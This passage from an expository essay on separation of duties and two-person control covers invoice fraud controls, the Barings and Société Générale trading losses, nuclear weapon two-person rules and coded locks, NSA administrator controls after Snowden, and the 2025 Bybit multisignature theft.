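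Some researchers at the 1987 workshop had thought existing military mechanisms, which attach labels to users and data, could do all this. Nash and Poland found that the proposed labels identified roles rather than individuals. If purchasing officers may both enter and verify invoices, the label "purchasing officer" cannot stop Shaw from verifying an invoice Shaw entered.

Nash and Poland also considered what happens at lunchtime, when the only person in the office who may authorize a payment has already entered the invoice. Strict software would make everyone wait. They expected staff to respond with a *workaround*, an unofficial way to bypass a control and get work done, such as borrowing a colleague's password. The log would then contain the wrong name, which is worse than a delay. Their solution lets a second qualified employee repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so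 that the first can authorize the payment. Two people still vouch for the invoice, although a clerk may hesitate to question figures that a supervisor has just typed.

Dynamic separation also has a gap, because Nash and Poland's rule applies to one item of data at a time, and a supplier's record and a supplier's invoice are different items. An officer with permission for both tasks could create a fake supplier and then verify its first invoice, acting only once on each item. To prevent this, a company needs either a rule that links the two items or a static ban on holding both permissions. The Australian and New Zealand guidance recommends the ban. Two dishonest officers could also verify each other's invoices indefinitely.

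Nash and Poland described a product that made such collusion harder. The RGL250 was a hand-held device that produced an eight-digit code to authenticate a payment instruction, and several thousand were in use. It required approval from one officer in a Green team and one in a Yellow team, and each day managers chose one or two officers from each team to be on duty. If each team had six officers and managers picked one from each at random, a corrupt pair with one member in each team would be on duty together on average 1 day in 36. The pair could still collude, but they would probably have a long wait.

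### Leave and job rotation

Some frauds need constant attention. In a scheme called *lapping*, a clerk steals one customer's payment on Monday and covers the gap with a second customer's payment on Tuesday. A third customer's payment must then cover the second's. No account looks overdue for long, but the clerk has to keep reassigning payments and occasionally answer a confused customer.

Mandatory leave interrupts this by requiring staff in sensitive jobs to take an unbroken holiday, often of a week or two, while somebody else does their work. The substitute tends to discover the fraud when a customer complains. Mandatory leave fails if the work piles up until the clerk returns, or if the clerk can log in from home. *Job rotation*, which moves people between posts, has a similar effect and also separates pairs who have learned to collude. Neither does much against a single large theft, or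 against a fake supplier whose monthly invoice looks routine to any substitute.

In the ACFE data, frauds by people who refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $94,000 when the perpetrator showed none of the behavioural warning signs on the survey's list. This fits the theory, but the investigators described each person's habits after establishing guilt, when a skipped vacation looks more suspicious. Many honest employees also skip vacations, which is a reason to make them mandatory for everyone, not only for those reluctant to take them.

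### Barings and Société Générale

In an investment bank, the *front office* makes trades and the *back office* confirms, records and settles them. Nick Leeson controlled both at the Singapore subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995 with losses of £827 million from his trading on exchanges in Singapore and Japan. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reviewed the collapse for other regulators.

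Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarized the findings of the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), for the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). Leeson began concealing unauthorized trades almost as soon as he arrived in 1992 as general manager and head trader. His cumulative losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. He also ran the back office, which made the deception easier. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking that responsibility away from him, but Barings did not. According to The Independent, which obtained confidential documents, the auditors made the recommendation in August and wanted it carried out immediately. Roughly three-quarters of the final loss came in the first weeks of 1995, so acting on the advice in the preceding months might have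 saved the bank.

The London office still had custody of most of the money, which should have limited the damage. But its managers sent funds to Singapore without independently checking the requests or reconciling them with any known trades. They generally believed they were lending to clients. That would have meant lending more than £300 million against only about £31 million of the clients' collateral, yet the credit committee never formally considered the lending. The inquiry thought managers should also have been suspicious of Leeson's trading because it appeared to earn extraordinary profits at no risk. The Singapore auditors had called the subsidiary's controls satisfactory. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore and he declined to cooperate.

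Société Générale, a French bank, had separated its front and back offices but still lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 while closing out unauthorized positions of about €50 billion. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had taken these positions, mainly on European share indexes. He entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, so the bank's overall risk looked small. He had previously worked in the department that processed trades and knew how to withdraw the false entries before anyone confirmed them with an outside party.

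The bank's inspectors reported that year that control staff had generally followed their procedures. Kerviel's activity had set off more than seventy alerts since 2006, and the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about his trading in late 2007. Staff usually asked Kerviel for an explanation and accepted it. This defeated the separation of duties, because reconciliation requires evidence the trader does not control. Staff could have obtained it by calling the supposed other party to each trade. The French Banking Commission fined the bank €4 million for serious failings in its internal controls. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, citing the bank's part in the loss.

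Both banks received warnings that turned out to be correct. At Société Générale, the separate department produced the warnings but had little reason to pursue a profitable trader whose answers sounded plausible. A division of duties that is sound on paper may achieve little if nobody's job depends on resolving the discrepancies it reveals.

### What the 2026 fraud data can and cannot establish

The ACFE study is the largest regular source on ordinary fraud, which is hard to judge from two bank failures. The association surveyed its certified fraud examiners in 2025 and asked each for the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. Half the losses were above $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted twelve months before anyone discovered it.

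Losses rose steeply with the number of people involved. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. The median duration was twelve months in every group, so larger groups generally took money faster. This is consistent with accomplices getting past controls that stop a lone thief. But bigger frauds may also simply need more people, in which case the size of the opportunity explains both the number of perpetrators and the size of the loss.

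For each of 18 controls, the association compared losses at organizations that had the control with losses at those that did not. Separation of duties was not one of the 18. The table shows results for some of the controls.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% lower |
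| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% lower |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% lower |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% lower |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% lower |
| Hotline for reports | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% lower |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% lower |

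Frauds also tended to end sooner where the controls existed. The median duration, for instance, was eight months with job rotation or mandatory vacation and twelve months without.

The last column shows how strongly each control is correlated with lower losses, not how much the control saves. It is hard to believe, for example, that adopting a code of conduct cuts theft in half. The association writes in one place that the presence of an internal control "reduced fraud losses by more than one-third", but its more careful statement elsewhere, that controls are "associated with" lower losses, is the right one.

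A further difficulty is that the survey covers only frauds that were detected and fully investigated, with a perpetrator reasonably well identified. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer the same five frauds, of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The first group discovers only the three largest, so its median recorded loss is $200,000. The second group also discovers the two smallest through surprise audits, so its median is $60,000. The second group's median is 70 percent lower, although both groups lost the same amount.

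The data may also be biased in the opposite direction, understating the value of the best preventive controls, because a control that deters a fraud altogether leaves no case to count. The study has no comparison group of organizations that escaped fraud, so it cannot show whether a control makes fraud less likely.

The detection figures are more informative because they show how real cases came to light. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, while account reconciliation revealed 5 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees. Divided duties may therefore matter partly because they give more employees a chance to notice something odd, though the association did not test this.

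Research on listed companies avoids part of the selection problem by starting with the controls and then looking for later fraud. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies disclose serious weaknesses in their financial controls. The peer-reviewed paper *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies that had reported such weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later. The link was strongest for weaknesses that affected a whole company rather than a particular account.

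This is better evidence than a comparison of known frauds, because the weaknesses were reported before the frauds were discovered. But it still does not show that weak controls cause fraud. Weak controls may give managers the opportunity to cheat, or managers who care little about honest accounts may both neglect the controls and commit the fraud. In the second case, a reported weakness would still be a useful warning, even if fixing it prevented no fraud. The research also concerns false company accounts, which are mostly the work of senior people, and may not apply to a clerk who invents a supplier.

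### What dividing the work cannot stop

Collusion defeats the division of duties. Two or more people took part in 49 percent of the ACFE cases, and the accomplice was often an outsider. For example, a purchasing officer may accept a bribe to choose an expensive supplier, who then delivers real goods and sends a real invoice. The storekeeper, the clerk and the cashier can all do their jobs honestly without noticing the bribe, because it never passes through the company's books. Corruption featured in 83 percent of the cases whose main perpetrator worked in purchasing. Adding another approver would help only if that person were harder to bribe, a possibility that researchers have tested in the laboratory.

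Senior managers can also use their authority to set a control aside, which auditors call *management override*. A finance director might tell a clerk to record an urgent invoice now and find the delivery note later. The clerk's duty is formally separate, but the clerk's job depends on the director. The investigators named override as the main weakness in 19 percent of cases. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. Executives control larger sums, so override cannot explain the whole difference. Organizations dismissed 52 percent of the owners and executives who were caught, compared with 75 percent of ordinary employees. Madison's point about motive applies here, since a clerk has little reason to resist a director whom the company may well keep.

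A company can make some overrides harder by letting clerks report them to the board, or by having the software reject any invoice without a delivery note, no matter who asks. These methods don't work against a bad decision that everyone carries out correctly. The forty chairs may have been unnecessary, or twice the price of equally good ones. But the office manager had the authority to order them, the storekeeper counted forty, and the cashier paid the right supplier £6,000, so the bank statement and the books will agree at the end of the month.

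## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

Controls on nuclear weapons have to stop a wrongful act before it happens, because nobody can undo a detonation. A company, by contrast, can resell chairs it doesn't need and may recover some of the money from a theft it discovers weeks later. The United States has released more about its nuclear procedures than any other nuclear power, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). Much of this material concerns a rule that nobody may work on a weapon, or launch one, alone.

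### Working on a weapon

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, ranks the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have a security clearance, be certified as reliable, and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized.

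Without knowledge of the task, the second person would be of little use. A sentry could confirm that a technician had spent an hour at an open panel, but could not tell whether the technician had repaired the weapon or sabotaged it. Pedersen found that a 1979 Navy-sponsored report called only for two people, while later Air Force instructions also required each of them to be able to detect a wrongful act.

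The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set out how two-person control worked in practice, until a broader instruction, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), replaced it. Units had to mark out *no-lone zones*, where at least two authorized people had to be present during any task. A violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. Supervisors could therefore enforce the rule without judging the person's intentions, which is a very pure form of institutionalized distrust. Two team members could briefly lose sight of each other, but only if neither could do any harm in the meantime.

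Several smaller provisions closed loopholes. Two people who both held only interim certificates could not form a team. The guard at the entrance could not count as the partner of somebody inside. A visitor who did not qualify needed two escorts, because one escort with an unqualified visitor would count as a lone individual. Teams could depart from the rule in an emergency that threatened people or the security of the weapon, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency. The Air Force also separated duties for tamper-evident seals, so that the staff who stored and counted them did not install them.

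### Launching a missile

During maintenance, one person can watch while the other works, but a launch requires two people to perform the same act together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch procedure at a preserved launch centre for American land-based Minuteman missiles. Two officers each turned a key, and the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. A second "vote" then had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. Crews also need a code from outside before they can launch, according to the Department of Defense.

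The second vote guards against collusion, a weakness of all two-person rules. Two officers who share long shifts underground have time to become friends, or to talk each other into an unauthorized launch. They would still fail unless they had the code and the help of people outside their launch centre.

The two officers check that a launch order is genuine, but they don't decide whether a launch is a good idea. Each also prevents the other from launching without a genuine order.

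### Coded locks and reliability screening

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It was developed because of worries about American weapons in allied countries. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook, opens with a report to President Kennedy about a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, on a runway in Germany or Turkey. According to the chapter, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly prepared to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and an American visitor told him to shoot the bomb instead.

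In June 1962 Kennedy ordered action on such locks, and a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims, which Pedersen reprints. The locks were to guard against a single "psychotic" individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to any group or foreign power that seized it. A two-person rule helps against the lone individual but does little against a whole unit that has decided to fire, or an army that has captured the bunker. A lock whose code is held elsewhere can stop both. The two principles can also be combined, as on some early locks where one person set half of the code and a second person set the rest, so neither knew all of it.

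Reliability screening is meant to keep unsuitable people from gaining access to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense lists a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of professional qualifications and an interview as parts of this screening. Supervisors keep evaluating people who pass and remove those who no longer meet the standard.

| Measure | Threat it mainly addresses | What can still defeat it |
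|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One insider acting alone, through malice or error | Two people who collude or make the same mistake |
| Permissive action link | Anyone who has the weapon but not the code | Someone who obtains the code |
| Reliability screening | An unstable, dishonest or impaired person who has access or seeks it | Someone who hides the problem, changes after the last check or acts under threat |

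Screening has failed in documented cases. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) summarizes Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. The reliability programme had certified a little over a fifth of the 5,000 service members there. Within one year, certified members were responsible for two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. None of these was an attack on a weapon, and four cases without a comparison group cannot show how much violence the programme prevented by excluding others. They do show that certification did not rule out lethal violence, even in a group of about a thousand.

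Schouten also cites research suggesting that insiders more often develop a harmful motive after joining than arrive with one. This favours continuing evaluation over a thorough check at the start, but continuing evaluation relies heavily on colleagues, who are often unwilling to report one another.

### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these demands the *always/never dilemma*. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) uses it to compare nuclear states, which have balanced the two demands differently at different times. Each person who can stop a wrongful launch can also stop a legitimate one, by refusing, making a mistake or being dead. In the terms used for computer networks, stopping a legitimate launch is a false denial.

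To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that the keyholders behave independently and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going along with an unauthorized launch and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a genuine order.

| Who must act | Unauthorized launch succeeds | Genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two people | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
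| All of three people | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 34 |
| Any two of three people | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

In the first three rows, each extra veto makes a wrongful launch a thousand times less likely and a failed order somewhat more likely. The last row is a *quorum*, a rule that at least *m* of *n* named parties must approve. It does better than a single keyholder on both counts, because the order can still be carried out if any one person is lost. A state can therefore ease the trade-off by adding a spare keyholder. But three pairs could now collude instead of one, and the advantage shrinks if a single attack could kill two keyholders.

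American planners faced this problem in the late 1970s, when they feared that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave its weapons intact but unusable. Their work on it helped inspire *secret sharing*, the branch of mathematics concerned with dividing a code among several people so that only certain combinations of them can reconstruct it. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an imaginary British example in which the code is the point where a secret line crosses an axis. Each cabinet minister receives one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a lone minister learns nothing useful, but any two ministers can draw the line and find the code.

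Armed forces have sometimes resisted the "never" side. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said Strategic Air Command, which ran the land-based missiles, kept the Minuteman codes set to all zeros until 1977 while assuring presidents otherwise. Other researchers say the zeros belonged to a less important code. American submarines still had no permissive action links in 1987, according to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites. The reasoning was that a launch required so many crew members that an accidental one was very unlikely. Another argument, from the "always" side, was that a submarine might have to retaliate after nobody was left in Washington to send a code. The current handbook, however, requires submarine crews to receive a code from outside.

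### The president's sole authority

In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein traces the practice to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman forbade further atomic bombings without his explicit authority. It became written policy in 1948. Other officials confirm that an order comes from the president and pass it on, but none has a legal veto. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, said that the secretary's role was mainly advisory and that a determined president could bypass it. Until then, many people had assumed that the secretary had a veto.

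Lewis and Tertrais explain the apparent contradiction by separating authority from ability. The president has the authority to order a launch but cannot physically carry it out, and the crews who can have no authority to decide. Two-person rules divide the ability to launch, which makes it more likely that weapons will be used only on the president's order. They do not protect against a terrible order from the president, which would pass every check because the checks establish only whether the order is genuine.

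People who find this acceptable often say that someone in the chain of command would refuse an insane order. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who would have demanded confirmation and a justification before firing in peacetime, but they expect most officers to obey out of military discipline, especially in a crisis. Wellerstein read testimony at a November 2017 Senate hearing as showing that the armed forces thought of refusal narrowly, as a question about the laws of war, and had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

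He also thinks that the usual example of a president who suddenly goes mad makes the problem look too easy. Mental illness can be subtle and methodical. A sane president, encouraged by aggressive advisers, might also respond disastrously to a real crisis, and officers would have little reason to treat the order as unlawful. A second approver would help most in such a case, because an official with a legal right to say no can object to bad judgment without committing mutiny.

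Wellerstein gives two main arguments against requiring a second approver. A president under attack may have only minutes to decide, and finding a second approver could use up that time. An enemy might also doubt that two people would agree to retaliate, or plan to kill one of them first, which could weaken deterrence. Democratic legitimacy is also a consideration, because voters choose the president, while cabinet members and generals are appointed.

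The argument from speed is much weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because no incoming missiles limit the time for a decision. Requiring a second approver only for first use would not slow retaliation, although officials might disagree in a crisis about whether an attack had really begun. Blair and Perry went further and argued that American forces should be able to absorb a first strike before responding, which would reduce the need for haste in both cases.

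The effect on deterrence is harder to assess. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard countries with collective decisions as less credible. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that a second approver would weaken deterrence, but it does not settle the matter, because outsiders cannot easily observe what an adversary believes. Lewis and Tertrais oppose giving Congress a veto. They propose instead that Congress require the president, when time allows, to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That would fall well short of a two-person rule, because the president could proceed even if all three objected.

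Officials in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel expect the decision to use nuclear weapons to involve several people, even where the prime minister may have sole legal authority. France and Russia are more like the United States, in that the decision rests with one elected president. Many countries also give a defence minister or the head of the general staff an important role, though the details are often unclear. Every nuclear state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people somewhere in the process. Most of these comparisons rely on what governments choose to disclose.

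### What a clean record can prove

No unauthorized nuclear launch is publicly known. The *rule of three* estimates how high the probability of one could still be, given this record. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound at the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small.

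If each of the seventy years without an unauthorized launch counts as one trial, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of such a launch is 3/70, or about 4 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one unauthorized launch in the next seventy years would be about 95 percent. The true rate may be far lower.

Counting smaller units of time does not lower the annual bound. Fifty crews on duty every day for seventy years would complete almost 1.3 million shifts, which gives a bound of about 2.3 in a million per shift. But those crews would complete 18,250 shifts a year, so the bound for a year is still about 4 percent.

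Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant and that outsiders would have learned of any event. If no officer has ever tried to launch without an order, the clean record mostly reflects the officers' character or successful screening rather than the two-key rule.

The Department of Defense sets numerical targets for accidents. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. Confirming that from experience alone would take three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation, so engineers rely on analysis and independent parts. They typically fit each weapon with two *stronglinks*, switches that open only for a particular pattern of signals. The two patterns differ so that a flaw in one switch does not disable the other. The target does not cover people who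 deliberately supply the right signals, and the published standards contain no equivalent figure for them.

### Insiders who stole nuclear material

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had been a trusted employee for many years.

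Their guide has ten lessons, most of them warnings against assuming that a control works. One lesson is that managers should not assume insiders act alone. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, and none considered a group of insiders one. A security system designed around that opinion would rely heavily on two-person rules and have few other controls to stop insiders who worked together.

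Colleagues may also fail to report what they notice. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

The controls themselves can also fail. In a study of 120 kinds of tamper-revealing seal, people could defeat every kind, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the inspections then in use. Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites, so adding guards does not always improve security, as Sagan has argued elsewhere. At the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee, the company that supplied the guards cheated for years on mock attacks. Managers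 told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and some guards disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. The company received outstanding scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

The Y-12 case matters for judging test results as well as guards, because a simulated attack loses its value as a test when the people being tested learn its details in advance. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so their guide shows how controls fail but not how often.

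### Crews that share a lapse

Two-person control works best when the partners' failures are independent. A *correlated failure* occurs when two checks fail together more often than they would by chance. Crew members are prone to this because they attend the same courses, answer to the same commanders and find the same rules tiresome. Pedersen cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency to change partners regularly to reduce complacency, but a new partner from the same unit may have picked up the same bad habits.

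In two lapses of this kind in 2013, launch officers at Minot in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two officers on duty slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The rules allowed one officer to nap only if the door was closed. The officer who stayed awake should have objected, but the two colluded in a minor way, for convenience. The Air Force punished both members of each crew.

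A larger case emerged at Malmstrom in January 2014, when the Air Force disclosed that launch officers had shared answers to a routine proficiency test. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, roughly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others were suspected of knowing about it and not reporting it. Nobody is known to have mishandled a weapon as a result. But the two-person rule depends on each partner being able to recognize the other's mistakes, and the test was part of the Air Force's evidence that they could. Cheating weakened that evidence for many crews at once, and adding a third officer from the same base would not have restored it.

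In 2007 a plane flew from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six cruise missiles that carried live nuclear warheads, although nobody on board knew it. The Air Force lost track of the weapons for 36 hours. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes five checks that should have prevented the flight:

- Handlers were meant to inspect the stored missiles against a schedule, but the schedule was out of date.
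- The ground crew should have waited for that inspection to finish before moving anything, and did not.
- The same crew should have looked to see whether the warheads were real, and did not.
- The driver called in the missiles' identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them.
- The navigator inspected the plane before take-off but not the wing that held the live missiles.

The five checks were not independent, because airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal schedule and people who expect others to check tend to check less carefully. If the checks had been independent and each had a 1 in 10 chance of missing the error, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times. If instead the base worked so casually on 1 day in 100 that all five checks failed, the overall chance of failure would be about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher.

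The mistake involved no hostile insider, but it also disabled the controls against one, because people who think a missile is unarmed have no reason to apply a two-person rule to it. After landing, the plane stood unguarded for nine hours. The Air Force had authorized a flight with unarmed missiles, and nobody compared that authorization with the missiles on the wing until a ground crew at Barksdale came to unload them.

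## Tying an approval to the exact action

The Air Force had approved the 2007 flight from Minot to carry missiles without live warheads, but the plane carried live ones. An approval is only useful if the action that follows is the one the approver examined. A *bound approval* is valid only for that exact action and lapses if the action changes. It is narrower than the access decisions in a zero-trust network, which determine who may open a resource but not what they do with it.

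Tying an approval to the exact action is difficult because approvers usually see only a description of the action. A finance manager sees an invoice for chairs rather than the chairs themselves, and a programmer reads text that other software will turn into a working program. The description can differ from the action, by accident or on purpose.

### Six steps from proposal to record

Joint approval usually involves six steps, and any one of them can fail while the other five work.

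| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Someone describes one complete action | The proposal omits part of the action or splits a harmful one into harmless-looking pieces |
| Display | The reviewer sees what the action will do | The screen shows a different action |
| Approve | The reviewer freely accepts or rejects it | The reviewer doesn't look, gives in to pressure, or is the proposer using a second account |
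| Bind | The system attaches the approval to that exact action | Someone changes the action and the approval still counts |
| Execute | The executor carries out the action once | The executor does something else, or repeats the action on the old approval |
| Log | A record that the participants cannot alter shows who approved what | Entries go missing or a participant edits them |

Many software companies follow these steps several times a day. Under mandatory *code review*, a programmer cannot add a change to the company's shared code until a second programmer has approved it. The review software shows the reviewer the old and new lines side by side. Once the reviewer approves, the software merges the change and records both names. Other programs then build the product from the code and install it on the company's servers. Code review mostly serves to catch honest mistakes, but it is also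 a two-person rule, because no programmer can alter the product alone.

Suppose a programmer named Patel gets approval for a ten-line change to a payroll program, then adds a line that sends everyone's bank details to an outside address. If the software attached the approval to the proposal's title, the new line would enter the shared code with the reviewer's name on it. A better system attaches the approval to a *hash*, a short string calculated from the exact contents of the change. Altering one character produces a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can in practice construct a second version with the same hash. When Patel adds the line, the hash changes and the approval lapses. Nash and Poland's invoice labels worked similarly, since a new price could clear the names of the people who had approved the old one.

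The reviewer approves the text of the code, but the servers run a program built from it. Anyone who controls the machine that builds the program, or the place where it is stored, can change the product without changing the reviewed code. A company can prevent this by having its servers reject any program whose hash does not match that of a program built from reviewed code. It must also decide who may turn off the review requirement, because an administrator with that power can act alone.

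### The NSA's two-person rule

System administrators are hard to supervise because they need broad access to keep computers running. Edward Snowden had such access as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, where he copied about 1.5 million sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, had similar authority over parts of the NSA's networks (The Washington Times, 2013).

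Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that Alexander was considering a rule requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present whenever anyone accessed highly sensitive data. The nuclear two-person rule has a similar requirement. By July Alexander had announced a version of his proposal in which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only teams of two could enter the locked server rooms. He said the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

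The security writer Bruce Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called two-man control effective but expensive. He thought the NSA could easily adopt it while working out what it really had to do about insiders. He noted that the US Navy had already put its encryption keys under two-man control after John Walker, one of its warrant officers, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

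A rule that a second administrator must be present ties approval only loosely to the action. The second administrator agrees to accompany the first, and any further protection depends on what the second one notices. An administrator may type dozens of commands in an hour, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so a partner who looks away for a minute may miss a theft. In code review, by contrast, the software keeps the change fixed until the reviewer has finished reading it.

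The rule also has to be put into practice. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) is an audit that Congress requested. The NSA had drawn up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven of these measures they considered especially important and visited four sites in 2016. They concluded that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. At three of the sites, they found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment.

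Unlocked server racks weaken physical security, and they also loosen the tie between an approval and a specific action. If two people have permission to enter a room and repair one server, locks on the other racks keep them away from the other servers. Without those locks, their approval in effect covers everything in the room.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA did not know in 2013 how many users had privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. Officials had relied on a spreadsheet they no longer had. They removed privileges from some users, invited them to reapply, and reported the result as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The same happened with staff who were allowed to move data on removable media. In some cases, officials wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it complete.

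The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the breach, and that no measure could remove all risk from insiders. The auditors accepted both points but said the agency should still have planned the work and measured its progress. Two years later, Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency's own inspector general had found the two-person access controls still weren't properly implemented. Like the audits of zero trust, these audits cannot measure how much the controls prevent, but they are strong evidence that such rules are much easier to announce than to carry out.

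### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security company Trail of Bits published the same day, calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. Later accounts put the loss at a little over $1.4 billion.

Bybit kept the money in a *cold wallet*, meaning that the secret keys controlling the funds stay offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, held the funds and would move them only after several authorized people had digitally signed the transaction. Bybit required at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, so this was a quorum like the one described for nuclear keyholders. Each signer used a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a key and has its own screen.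 The signers prepared and viewed transactions on Safe{Wallet}, a website run by another company, Safe.

The thieves first compromised their target's supplier, Safe. The security firm Sygnia investigated the theft and concluded that hackers had taken control of a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Safe's own statement also traced the attack to a developer's machine, as CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports. The hackers got in by deceiving someone, according to a report cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Sygnia attributed the attack to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

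On 19 February the hackers altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. The new code lay dormant for two days, according to the timeline in Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. The hackers had designed it specifically for Bybit's signers, so other customers had little chance of noticing anything wrong.

On 21 February, Bybit staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a "warm" wallet, which held money for more immediate use. The signers saw the transfer they expected on the website, but the altered code had replaced the underlying transaction with one that gave the hackers control of the cold wallet. The signers approved it, and the hackers emptied the wallet. They stole assets including 400,000 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident*. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after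 the theft, Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

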